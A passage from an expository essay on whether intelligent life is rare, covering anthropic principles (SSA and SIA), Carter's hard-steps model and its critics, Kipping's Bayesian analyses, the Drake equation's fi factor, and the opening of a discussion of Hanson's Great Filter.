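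Tomasik points out in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that the method works well in small finite cases but not in a sufficiently large multiverse. In an infinite universe, someone with your memories almost certainly exists on either hypothesis, so we can't use the method to reject Hard Intelligence or to learn anything from crows. This is a serious weakness here, because Hard Intelligence is plausible only in an enormous universe.

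Brewer and colleagues object that Neal's method is too presumptuous even in a finite universe. They imagine a woman who has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing of astronomy. Suppose her initial beliefs about how often life arises are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. By Neal's method, she will conclude from her existence alone, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues avoid this by treating her as selected at random from all observers, as under SSA. If life is more common, there are more people she could have been, but each is less likely to be selected, and the two effects cancel.

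They also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't matter if the class is large enough. The fraction of people who are Welsh equals the fraction who live in the United Kingdom multiplied by the fraction of those who are Welsh. Enlarging the class from the United Kingdom to the world adds a factor, but it doesn't change what a Welsh birth implies about the Welsh share of the United Kingdom. This works for nested populations, but it doesn't fully solve the problem for the evolution of intelligence. If the class grows from conscious observers to all animals, their formula favours worlds where a large share of animals are intelligent, so someone still has to decide which creatures to include.

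The preprint *Antropocentric Bias* rejects this style of reasoning altogether, arguing that it is incoherent and has no proper connection with ordinary selection effects in statistics. Even if that is right, the simplest form of the argument from crows still works, because cancelling h requires only the usual rules of conditional probability.

### Which hypotheses survive?

The table applies to a universe large enough that observers would evolve even if Hard Intelligence were true, and it uses evolved civilisations as the reference class for SSA. "Extreme" means odds like one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

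| Hypothesis | Under SSA | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Easy throughout | Survives, helped by pre-emption | Strongly favoured, unless intelligence would usually evolve much earlier than ours did |
| Extreme barrier before or at the first nervous systems | Survives | Practically ruled out |
| Extreme barrier between simple nervous systems and complex cognition | Very unlikely, if other animals' brains are enough like our ancestors' to scale | Practically ruled out |
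| Moderate barrier after complex cognition, passed on one planet in 1,000 | Survives | Loses by a factor of about 1,000 to a barrier that every planet passes |
| Extreme barrier after complex cognition | Survives | Practically ruled out |

Someone who is unsure which principle is right could average the probabilities the two give, weighted by their confidence in each. If Hard Intelligence starts at even odds, our existence alone leaves it at 50 per cent under SSA and reduces it to practically zero under SIA. Equal confidence in the two principles therefore puts it at 25 per cent, and even 90 per cent confidence in SIA leaves it at 5 per cent. Only someone who is almost certain that SIA is correct can use it to dismiss extreme difficulty.

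## What does the timing of evolution say about hard steps?

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of about 5.5 billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this late arrival is evidence that observers are very unlikely to evolve. His argument doesn't depend on comparing animals, so it can apply to stages that evidence from convergent evolution doesn't cover, both before the first nervous systems and after complex cognition.

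### Carter's coincidence

The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, while the time observers take to evolve depends on biology. Carter saw no reason why the two should be similar. For all we know in advance, the expected time for observers to evolve could be a million years or a trillion.

Carter compared the expected time for observers to evolve with the Sun's lifetime. If the expected time were much shorter, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it were about the same, two unrelated processes would happen to take about equally long, which he thought implausible. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would have to do so within the time available, usually fairly late, as Earth did. Carter therefore concluded that the expected time is much longer than the time available, and that observers like us are rare.

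The argument relies on us having no idea how long evolution should take. Shulman and Bostrom start with a very broad range of possible times, only a small part of which lies between 1 and 10 billion years. Someone with a biological or geological reason to expect a few billion years can reject that starting point.

### Why hard steps take equally long

Carter proposed that the improbability comes from a small number of hard steps. Suppose that a step has an expected wait of τ, which is much longer than the habitable period T. Its chance of happening is then nearly the same in every year of that period, and its chance of happening at all is about T/τ. If intelligence requires n such steps in a fixed order, the chance that they all happen in time is

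P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

The formula includes n! (1 × 2 × … × n) because only one of the n! possible orders of the steps counts. With five steps that each have an expected wait of 55 billion years, about one planet in 12 million completes all five. A planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to do so, because P grows as Tⁿ.

Now consider only the planets that succeed. Each step was about equally likely to happen at any moment, so every set of dates in the right order is about equally likely. The dates therefore behave like n points dropped at random into the habitable period and then sorted. The points divide the period into n + 1 intervals with the same average length:

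average interval = T / (n + 1)

One of these intervals is the time left after the final step. The formula no longer contains the expected waits, so on successful planets, a step with an expected wait of 50 billion years takes about as long as one with an expected wait of 50 trillion.

Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) illustrates this with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials of ten numbers each, and take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open, respectively. If the person had unlimited time, we could probably tell which lock was which from how long each took to open.

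Suppose instead that everyone has one hour to open all five locks, and that we hear only about the successes. In Hanson's sample success, the locks took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The first two times probably belong to the two easiest locks, but we can't tell the other three locks apart by their times. Even if one lock took a million years on average, it would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a typical success. The dates of evolutionary steps can likewise suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

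### How many hard steps fit?

On planets that succeed, the chance that the last step happens within a time t is (t/T)ⁿ. The table uses a T of 5.5 billion years.

| Hard steps (n) | Expected time left (billion years) | Successes within 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 37% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 2% |

Earth will remain habitable for about another 1 billion years, so the timing of our evolution fits five hard steps best. But this timing is only 2.2 times as probable with five hard steps as with one, and 1.7 times as probable with five as with 12. It is much stronger evidence against very large numbers of steps. With 100 hard steps, intelligence would evolve as early as ours did in only about two of every billion cases where it evolved in time.

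Estimates of the number of hard steps have changed with estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable. Carter originally assumed that it would do so until the Sun ran out of hydrogen, about 5 billion years from now, and settled on one or two steps. In later climate models, the brightening Sun ends complex life much sooner. Watson's (2008) best guess was four steps. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, preferred five, or six if life began on Mars. Mills and colleagues cite estimates of between 1 and 1.9 billion years for the time left. If the higher figure is right, the best fit falls to about three steps.

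Carter's six steps were the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and humans. Mills and colleagues, who criticize the model, compile a similar list of the most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps on their list average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. They accept that this spacing makes the model more plausible.

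The even spacing is weaker support for the model than it seems. Random points have equal gaps only on average, and a typical set has some very short gaps and some long ones. If five hard steps fell at random, all four gaps between them would exceed half a billion years only about 10 per cent of the time. The candidates are therefore more evenly spaced than the model predicts, which may be a result of how people chose them. Published lists contain anything from one or two steps to ten, and some authors require candidates to be roughly evenly spaced, so the spacing of their lists isn't independent evidence for the model.

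### How many could be in the evolution of brains?

Suppose that there were five hard steps and that the last produced humans, 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. The other four then fall at random in the time before it. The chance that at least one of them falls in the last x billion years is

1 − (1 − x/4.5)⁴

| Period | Length (million years) | Chance of another hard step |
|---|---|---|
| Since our lineage split from Neanderthals | Up to 0.765 | 0.07% |
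| Since it split from chimpanzees | 6 | 0.5% |
| Since the last common ancestor with birds | 320 | 26% |
| Since the last common ancestor with octopuses | 560 | 41% |

The evolution of humans from apes was almost certainly too quick to include two hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom similarly infer that there was at most one after the split from chimpanzees. If walking upright, making tools and learning to talk had each required extraordinary luck, we would expect them to be hundreds of millions of years apart. One of them could still have been a hard step, and the dates put no limit on how improbable it was.

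Another hard step could have occurred since our common ancestor with octopuses, though the chance of two or more is only 8 per cent. If one did, the earlier comparison with birds suggests that it came before our lineage split from theirs, perhaps in the early vertebrate brain.

These figures assume that a step is permanent once it has happened, but an asteroid could wipe out every species that had taken it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that long gaps between steps would then be riskier, so successful planets would tend to have shorter ones, and Carter's model would underestimate the number of hard steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* develops this idea. If disasters threaten large animals more than microbes, the late steps would be the most tightly clustered, and the chances in the table would be too low. But Shulman and Bostrom think plausible rates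 of catastrophe would have only a modest effect, because a longer period also gives evolution more opportunities to succeed.

### Was the last step hard at all?

Because human-level intelligence evolved early in our case, we can use our own success to distinguish an average wait of 100 million years for it from one of 100 billion. We can't do this using only the failures of other clever lineages. We can again suppose that five lineages have each had complex cognition for about 15 million years, and that large animals could survive for another billion years.

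If human-level intelligence took an average of 100 billion years to evolve in each lineage, most planets would never produce it. On the few that did, it would be about equally likely to appear at any time in the 1,015 million years available, so only 1.5 per cent of successes would come in the first 15 million years. With an average wait of 100 million years per lineage, 53 per cent would. Among planets where it evolves, our exact date is about 24 times as probable with the shorter wait.

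This is fairly good evidence against a hard step after complex cognition. It also avoids the objection that a change may be quick but take a very long time to begin, because it measures the time from when animals became clever, not from when hominins began to change.

However, if large animals had only another 200 million years, the factor would fall from 24 to about 5. The necessary starting point may also have been older than complex cognition, in which case our ancestors waited longer than 15 million years. And the argument applies only to a barrier that lineages have repeated chances to pass, so it can't be used to detect the dead-end brain designs discussed earlier.

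### Estimating the odds from four dates

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead chose up to four steps and used their dates to estimate how hard each one was. In their main calculation, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, life began 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells appeared 1.8 billion years ago, sex appeared 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence evolved about now. Earth stays habitable for 5.2 billion years in total.

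They needed a prior, meaning an initial belief about how long each step should take. Their prior treated every power of ten as equally likely, from about five minutes, slightly less than bacteria need to divide, to 10¹⁹ years. They then calculated how probable the actual dates would be for each combination of expected waits, counting only planets on which every step happened in time.

The table shows how much probability they end up giving to different odds of success on an Earth-like planet.

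| Steps included | Better than 1 in 100, before using the dates | Better than 1 in 100, after | Better than 1 in 10¹², after | Better than 1 in 10²⁴, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

With all four steps, they estimate an 89 per cent chance that the odds are worse than one in 10²⁴. Odds that low would probably mean that we are alone in the observable universe.

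The result is so pessimistic because the dates rule out short expected waits but not long ones. A step that took a billion years is unlikely to have an expected wait of 100 million years. But its expected wait could be 100 billion years or 10¹⁹ years, because planets where intelligence evolved would look the same in either case.

The result therefore depends heavily on the prior. Once the dates have ruled out waits shorter than 1 billion years, roughly ten powers of ten remain between there and the prior's upper limit of 10¹⁹ years, and only the first of them is below 10 billion. If the upper limit were 10¹² years, only three would remain, and a wait of less than 10 billion years would be about three times as likely.

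Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their upper limit on the expected wait for each step, 10¹⁹ years, is arbitrary, and they calculate how far they would have to lower it to change the result. With three steps, they would have to lower it to about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that the odds of success are better than one in ten, and to about 6 billion years to get a 50 per cent probability. They reasonably regard such low limits as unrealistic, but nobody can justify 10¹⁹ years either, so the exact percentages in the table mean little.

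One argument for very long waits is that a step may need many things to be right at once. If it needs 40 yes-or-no features, a random combination has about one chance in a trillion of being correct. But natural selection can make such a random search unnecessary. A protein chain of 300 amino acids has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, far too many to search at random, yet most proteins fold correctly within seconds because evolution has favoured sequences that fold easily. There was no natural selection before life began, so the argument is stronger for the origin of life than for the evolution of intelligence, where useful changes can accumulate one at a time.

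Better fossils would probably not change the result much. Even if complex cells had appeared 3 billion years ago, the expected wait for them could exceed a trillion years. But evidence that life began within 5 million years of the Earth becoming habitable would show that its origin is not extremely rare. (A later section discusses David Kipping's analysis of how early life began.) A second independent origin of any step would also rule out extremely long waits for it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not count multicellular life as a hard step because it is thought to have evolved more than 40 times.

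By the same reasoning, complex cognition can't be an extremely hard step if crows and apes evolved it separately. The timing analysis combines language, symbolic thought and everything in between into one "intelligence" step, so its result is compatible with a smooth path to ape-level cognition. It is also compatible with intelligence being easy if an earlier step was hard enough.

Red dwarfs are small stars that can last for a trillion years. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model, the chance that observers evolve rises so steeply with time that far more would evolve around red dwarfs if planets there were as suitable for life as ours. Since we orbit a different kind of star, they predict that something makes red dwarf systems at least 10,000 times less suitable. If astronomers found that these planets were good places for complex life, that would be a serious problem for the model.

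They also assume SSA-style reasoning. If they use SIA instead, extremely long waits become practically impossible, as the previous section explained.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can suggest several. In their alternative model, there are no hard steps, and each innovation evolved fairly soon after the environment allowed it. They use Vermeij's work on singularities to help explain why some innovations seem to have evolved only once.

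Their main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, when oxygen rose permanently above 0.001 per cent of today's level. For most of the next 1.5 billion years it was probably between 1 and 10 per cent of today's level, though it may have been much lower. It stabilised near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago.

| Innovation | Oxygen required (share of today's level) | When the Earth had enough |
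|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53 to 59% | About 400 million years ago |
| Open fires | At least 88% | About 400 million years ago |

The figure for humans comes from the highest permanent settlements, where the air is thinnest. On these figures, humans could not have survived for long on Earth during the first 91 per cent of its history. The figure for fire implies that industry based on burning fuel would have been impossible then too, which matters for technological intelligence.

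It is less clear whether low oxygen delayed the evolution of animals. Some estimates suggest that there was enough oxygen hundreds of millions of years before animals appear in the fossil record, and others that there was barely enough until shortly before. In one experiment, clusters of yeast became much larger with no oxygen and at 72 per cent of today's level, but stayed near their original size at 27 per cent. Low oxygen may have held back large bodies in the same way. However, yeast lacks the whip-like structures that the single-celled ancestors of animals probably used to move water past themselves.

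Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two steps on the list, because the origin of life and oxygen-producing photosynthesis both came before there was any oxygen in the air. Mills and colleagues suggest that life could not begin until oceans had formed and sterilising impacts had stopped, and that photosynthetic bacteria may have needed the sea to cool first. Some evidence puts early sea temperatures above 70°C, about the highest temperature at which such bacteria can grow today, but many climate models give between 0 and 40°C.

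The oxygen thresholds are good evidence against Carter's assumption that the Earth was equally suitable throughout its history. They are weaker evidence that the steps were easy, because a lack of oxygen explains why an innovation did not happen earlier, but not why it eventually happened. Even after there was enough oxygen for them, complex cells took perhaps 300 to 600 million years to appear, and humans took 400 million.

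Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a similar idea by assuming that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. This made short waits more likely, but they still assigned more than 60 per cent probability to odds worse than one in a trillion. Since they used the same prior, the result mainly shows that a shorter delay does not rule out a very long expected wait.

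Carter accepted that if astronomical or geological causes had delayed the rise of oxygen until the last billion years, his estimate would fall to one or two hard steps. But he thought it more likely that life caused the rise. Photosynthetic bacteria produced oxygen, and later organisms helped it build up when their remains were buried, which took carbon out of circulation. If one of those biological changes was a hard step, the rise of oxygen was a result of that step rather than an alternative to it.

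Mills and colleagues reply that photosynthesis itself may not have been hard, and that once it existed the rise of oxygen was probably only a matter of time. They admit this is unproven. If most planets with photosynthesis never accumulate enough oxygen, there would still be a hard step, but it would be geological. They claim to offer a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation of it.

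### Hanson's reply

Hanson responded to a preprint of their paper in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He distinguishes four things that can happen on the way to a civilisation. Progress may be delayed until conditions are suitable, or by a process that takes a fairly fixed time. It may also be delayed until a rare event happens, with repeated chances for it to occur, as with Carter's hard steps. Or there may be only one chance for an event to happen, and the result is permanent.

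He accepts that each known step might have been delayed until the environment allowed it. His first objection is that Mills and colleagues don't explain why the steps are roughly evenly spaced, or why the typical gap is about as long as the time the Earth has left. Both follow from the model if there were several hard steps, and he thinks the match would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

The coincidence is less remarkable than he suggests. Any list of five steps that starts soon after the Earth formed and ends with humans will have an average gap of about a billion years, which is also about the time left. A list of two or 15 steps would not match. Since people disagree about which steps to list, the match only modestly supports his view.

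His second objection is that we see no sign of other civilisations. From this he estimates that civilisations visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies. If none of the steps behind us was hard, something else must make such civilisations very rare. It could be an unlikely starting condition, such as a planet's mass or composition, or an obstacle we have yet to face. He can fairly ask for an explanation, but we cannot tell from the lack of visible civilisations which step is improbable. The objection bears on the Great Filter, which a later section examines.

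The published version of the paper (*Science Advances*, 2025) includes some changes that Hanson had asked for. The preprint had described the Great Filter as a single unlikely step and called it "dubiously justified". The authors dropped that phrase, corrected the description to a step or set of steps, and added a mention of steps that have only one chance to occur on a planet. But Hanson notes that they still expect technology to be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets if their model is right. He replies that almost all of the improbability would then have to lie between our present stage and a civilisation visible from far away, a possibility they do not discuss.

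The two models can also be combined. If some of the time was spent waiting for the environment, Carter's formula applies to the time that remains. Suppose that such delays took up 3 billion of the past 4.5 billion years. That would leave an effective period of 2.5 billion years for the hard steps, counting the billion years still to come, and the best fit would fall from five hard steps to two. Shulman and Bostrom likewise note that built-in delays lower the upper limit on the number of hard steps.

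Astronomers may eventually be able to test part of this by studying the atmospheres of distant planets. If many older Earth-like planets have plenty of oxygen, neither photosynthesis nor the rise of oxygen can be a very hard step. If many such planets show signs of life but almost none has oxygen, one of those two steps is probably very hard. Astronomers could not tell from the atmosphere whether a planet with animals usually goes on to produce anything like a human.

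## On what fraction of living planets does technological intelligence evolve?

In 1961 Drake wrote an equation to organise a meeting on extraterrestrial intelligence at Green Bank, West Virginia. The Drake equation gives the average number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect at any one time:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each planetary system. Life begins on a fraction fl of those planets, and intelligence evolves on a fraction fi of the planets with life. A fraction fc of the resulting civilisations send signals we could detect, for L years on average. Evidence from animal minds bears mainly on fi.

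Researchers define fi differently. If "intelligence" means complex cognition, a planet with crows but no civilisation counts. Mussini counts only species able to develop a technological civilisation, and defines a narrower fraction, fs, that covers only the evolution from animals to such a species. Kipping (discussed below) requires a society that can date its planet's earliest life and predict the planet's future climate, which would be hard to do without technology.

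It is clearer to split the fraction into four, each of which applies only to planets that have passed the stage before:

fi = complex cells × animals × complex cognition × technological intelligence

This makes fi the fraction of living planets that ever produce a technological civilisation. The estimates below cover different parts of this product, so they can't be compared directly.

### Guesses since Green Bank

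Drake and his colleagues guessed in 1961 that both fl and fi were 1, so every habitable planet would eventually have intelligent life. For the other factors, they guessed that one star forms per year, 20 to 50 per cent of stars have planets, each system has one to five habitable planets, and 10 to 20 per cent of civilisations communicate, for 1,000 to 100 million years (L). Multiplying the lowest guesses gives 20 civilisations, and multiplying the highest gives 50 million. Most of this range comes from L. If fi were one in a million, the highest guesses for the other factors would give only 50 civilisations.

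*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that later guesses for fi mostly lie between 0.001 and 1. This range measures how much the guessers disagree. It doesn't rule out an fi of one in a billion, because nobody had observations that could.

### Rerunning the Earth

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to use the dates when life and intelligence appeared on Earth, rather than guesses, to estimate how often each would arise if we could rerun the Earth's history many times. He modelled the origin of life and the later evolution of intelligence as two events, each equally likely to happen in any year once it was possible. Both had to happen within the 5.3 billion years for which he expected the Earth to suit creatures like us.

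He found odds of about 3:2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again. These odds compare the hypothesis that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than it did on Earth with an average over all possible rates, so they don't mean there is a 60 per cent chance that fi is tiny.

A simplified calculation shows why the dates are such weak evidence of how often intelligence evolves. Suppose that life began 4.1 billion years ago and that intelligence then had 5 billion years to evolve. Among reruns that produce intelligence, our date is 1.3 times as probable if intelligence almost never evolves as it is if intelligence evolves in half of all reruns, 2.6 times as probable as it is if the figure is 90 per cent, and about 9 times as probable as it is if the figure is 99 per cent. The date is therefore some evidence against near-certainty, but it can't distinguish a probability of one in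 a thousand from one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Kipping's starting beliefs matter more than the dates. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, explain the idea behind them with an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Someone adds an unknown chemical to a long row of beakers of water. We should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none, because it would be a coincidence if the small differences between beakers decided the matter. Kipping therefore used a prior that is highest near 0 and 1:

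p(f) ∝ 1 / √(f × (1 − f))

This prior gives only a 2 per cent probability to fractions below one in a thousand, and 0.06 per cent to fractions below one in a million, so it almost excludes Hard Intelligence before we consider any evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' prior gives far more probability to tiny fractions, which is the main reason their conclusions about the same planet were so much more pessimistic than Kipping's. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, goes further and allows for odds as low as one in 10 to the power of 10¹²². His prior favours our being isolated, but not strongly.

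The beaker argument is also weaker for planets. Kipping and Lewis say it holds even if conditions vary greatly, because there is no reason to expect them to straddle the unknown point where the outcome changes. But the more conditions vary, the more likely they are to include that point. Living planets may differ enough in age, water and temperature that intermediate values of fi are quite plausible.

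Kipping and Lewis argue that the fraction of planets with a technological species is probably not close to 1, since we see no sign of others. Their argument is about the fraction that have such a species now, which could be tiny even if one evolved on every living planet (fi = 1). If every living planet produced one civilisation that lasted 10,000 years out of 5 billion, only two in a million would have one at any given time.

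### An earlier start for life

Kipping's later work strengthens the case that life begins easily, but it does not update his odds for intelligence. An early start is not straightforward evidence of an easy one. If intelligence usually takes about 4 billion years to evolve, only planets where life began early will have observers. Kipping derived the minimum odds in favour of a fast origin of life over a slow one after allowing for this. With T for the habitable period and t for the time before the first evidence of life, they are

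T / (2t)

This version of the formula applies when t is small enough, as it is for the earliest dates. Microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago gave odds of about 3:1 under a slightly different formula, and disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago gave about 9:1. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) used a new genetic estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. That is only about 200 million years after the first oceans, and gives odds of 13:1.

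The genetic estimate may be wrong, and conditions like the early Earth's may be rare. The result also depends on prior beliefs. Someone who thought a slow origin 1,000 times as likely as a fast one should still think it 77 times as likely after seeing the evidence. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) reached a similar conclusion: life's early start is compatible with an arbitrarily low chance of life beginning. But if Kipping is right about a fast origin, more of the uncertainty about how many civilisations exist comes from fi, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves.

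### Continents and plate tectonics

Another approach is to ask how many planets have the conditions that intelligence needs. Stern and Gerya (2024), in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, replace fi with the product of two fractions: the fraction of habitable planets with both large continents and oceans, and the fraction of those planets that have had plate tectonics for at least 500 million years.

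Stern and Gerya argue that early life needed water for nutrients, physical support and protection from ultraviolet light, while a technological species needs land because it must master fire and electricity. Plate tectonics matters because it raises mountains, whose erosion washes phosphorus and other nutrients into the sea. It also helps bury carbon, which lets oxygen build up, and it keeps creating and destroying habitats. Stern and Gerya think modern plate tectonics began between 1 billion and 541 million years ago, and that this is why animals evolved then.

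Stern and Gerya estimate the fraction of planets with both continents and oceans from the amount of surface water. They calculate that on a planet the size of the Earth, water must make up between 0.007 and 0.027 per cent of the mass, or 0.3 to 1.2 times what the Earth's oceans contain. With less water, the ridges where new sea floor forms would not stay submerged, and with more, the sea would cover nearly all the land. But planets may form with anything from no water to 55 per cent water by mass. Stern and Gerya adjust the permitted range for planets of different sizes and divide its width by the width of the possible range, which gives a fraction of between 0.016 and 1.1 per cent.

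For plate tectonics, they start from an estimate that only a third of stars have the right composition to give their planets suitable rocks. They halve this because about half of rocky planets are probably too small, which leaves at most 17 per cent. Multiplying this by their other fraction gives an upper limit on fi of between one in 33,000 and one in 500.

Dividing one width by the other assumes that every amount of water is equally likely, so that planets with 30 per cent water are as common as planets with almost none. The result depends heavily on this assumption. For a rocky planet that gets its water from icy bodies, Stern and Gerya cite a range of 0.008 to 3.8 per cent water. If every amount in that range is equally likely, about 0.5 per cent of Earth-sized planets have the right amount, compared with about 20 per cent if every tenfold interval is equally likely.

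Some independent evidence supports a low figure. In simulations of planets around red dwarfs, between 0.06 and 0.22 per cent had the right amount of water, though those planets may not represent planets around stars like the Sun. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* cites a separate estimate that a few per cent of planets have a favourable mix of land and water, which is above the top of Stern and Gerya's range.

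Some of this rarity may belong in fl rather than fi. According to *Water Versus Land on Temperate Rocky Planets*, one leading hypothesis about the origin of life requires pools that repeatedly dry out and refill, which a planet covered by ocean could not have. If that hypothesis is right, every living planet has some land, and counting the lack of land against fi as well would count it twice. Geologists also disagree about when plate tectonics began. Many think it was more than 2.5 billion years ago, in which case its onset can't explain why animals appeared so much later.

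Even if the planetary estimates are right, they give only an upper limit on fi. Stern and Gerya set fi equal to the product of these two fractions, which assumes that every living planet with continents, oceans and long-lasting plate tectonics produces a civilisation. Any biological obstacle to this would make fi lower. Comparing animals on a single planet can't test those estimates.

### From animals to technology

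Mussini concludes from the recent and repeated evolution of clever animals that the step from animals to a technological species is probably not what limits the number of civilisations. He is comparing this step with others, and gives no value for fs. If complex cells evolve on one living planet in a billion, fs could be one in a thousand and this step would still not be the main obstacle.

We can roughly estimate the odds for the last part of this stretch using the previous section's assumptions of five clever lineages and another billion years for large animals. If each lineage takes 100 million years on average to produce a technological species, almost every such planet will have one. The fraction falls to 39 per cent if the average wait is 10 billion years, 5 per cent if it is 100 billion, and 0.05 per cent if it is 10 trillion. The timing of our own success favours the shorter waits,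 so Mussini's view is reasonable for planets that already have animals like ours, but we can't infer from this how many planets have such animals.

### Why best guesses mislead

Multiplying a best guess for each factor gives a single number, which hides how uncertain the guesses are. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord show that this method can make an empty galaxy look almost impossible when it is quite likely.

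To see how this works for fi alone, suppose our galaxy has a million other living planets and we think five values of fi are equally likely.

| Value of fi | Expected civilisations | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0% |
| One in a thousand | 1,000 | Practically 0% |
| One in a million | 1 | 37% |
| One in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| One in a trillion | 0.000001 | Practically 100% |

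The average of the five expected numbers is about 200,000, but the average chance that there are none is 47 per cent. Almost all of the 200,000 comes from the first row, which has only a one in five chance of being right. Someone who used only the average value of fi, about 0.2, would rule out an empty galaxy.

Sandberg and colleagues calculated the distribution of results for the whole Drake equation in two ways. First they picked a published guess for each factor at random, multiplied the guesses together, and repeated this many times. The average result was 53 million civilisations, but 30 per cent of the results were below one. They then replaced the published guesses with their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty. The average was still 27 million, but the median was 0.32, and the probability of a value below one was 52 per cent.

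This is a strong objection to treating the average as a prediction, but it isn't evidence that fi is small. Nearly all the pessimism comes from fl, for which their uncertainty spans hundreds of powers of ten. For fi they used the range of published guesses, 0.001 to 1. Even when they set every factor except fl to its most optimistic published value, they found a 41 per cent chance of fewer than one civilisation.

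The example also depends on how we reason from our own existence. Under SIA, we should weight each row by the number of civilisations it predicts, which gives the first row a probability of 99.9 per cent. Someone who accepts SIA therefore has much less reason to expect an empty galaxy, at least until they consider that we see no other civilisations.

### What do scientists think?

A recent survey seems to show that most experts are optimistic about extraterrestrial life. Between February and June 2024, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues asked researchers whether basic, complex and intelligent extraterrestrial life is likely to exist (*Surveys of the Scientific Community on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Life*, 2025). The sample of 1,055 scientists included 521 astrobiologists, according to Vickers, Taylor and McMahon in *Do aliens exist?* Among the astrobiologists, 86.6 per cent agreed that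 basic life is likely. Fast Feed's short summary of the survey, *Does Extraterrestrial Life Exist?*, gives 67.4 per cent agreement for complex life and 58.2 per cent for intelligent life.

We can learn little about fi from these answers. The survey asked whether intelligent life exists, not how often it evolves. If the universe has 10²² living planets, an fi of one in 10²¹ would give about ten civilisations, so a scientist could agree with the statement and believe that intelligence is extraordinarily rare.

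Agreement among experts is most useful when they have separate evidence or a record of correct predictions. Astrobiologists have neither, because Earth is the only planet any of them knows to have life. Vickers and colleagues report that scientists who expect life elsewhere point to the number of habitable environments and the chance of life beginning in each. Sandberg and colleagues criticise this reasoning, since even a large number of planets doesn't guarantee life elsewhere if the chance on each could be small enough to offset it. The most informative result may be that fewer scientists agree that intelligent life exists elsewhere than agree that basic life does, which suggests that many see the later steps as a serious additional obstacle.

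### How much do clever animals narrow the range?

The animal evidence mainly narrows our estimate of the third of the four fractions that make up fi, at least for planets with animals like the common ancestor of birds and mammals. It hardly changes our estimates of the first two, because all the clever lineages share a single origin of complex cells and of animals. Our estimate of the fourth depends on when humans built a civilisation and on the failure of the other clever lineages to build one.

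Suppose that before looking at any animals, we thought each of the four fractions could lie anywhere between one in a million and one. Their product, fi, could then be as low as one in 10²⁴. If we concluded from studying clever animals that complex cognition evolves on at least one in ten planets with animals, the lower limit would rise only to one in 10¹⁹. The uncertainty about that one fraction would shrink from six powers of ten to one, but the uncertainty about fi would still span 19.

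## Is the evolution of intelligence part of the Great Filter?

No civilisation from another star has colonised the Earth, and astronomers see no sign that one has rebuilt a star or a galaxy. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) infers that at least one step from dead matter to a civilisation visible across space must be extremely improbable. He calls the combined improbability of all the steps the Great Filter.

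Hanson, an economist, notes that living things tend to spread into any habitat they can use. If travel to other stars is possible, he expects at least a few of our descendants to settle them, even if most stay at home. He puts our chance of starting such an expansion within a million years at better than one in a thousand. The settlers would probably change what they used, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors. Yet physicists can explain the stars and galaxies we see as lifeless matter. Apparently, none of the billion trillion (10²¹) stars in the visible universe has produced an expansion that we could see by now.

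Hanson lists nine steps, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. The right star system
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
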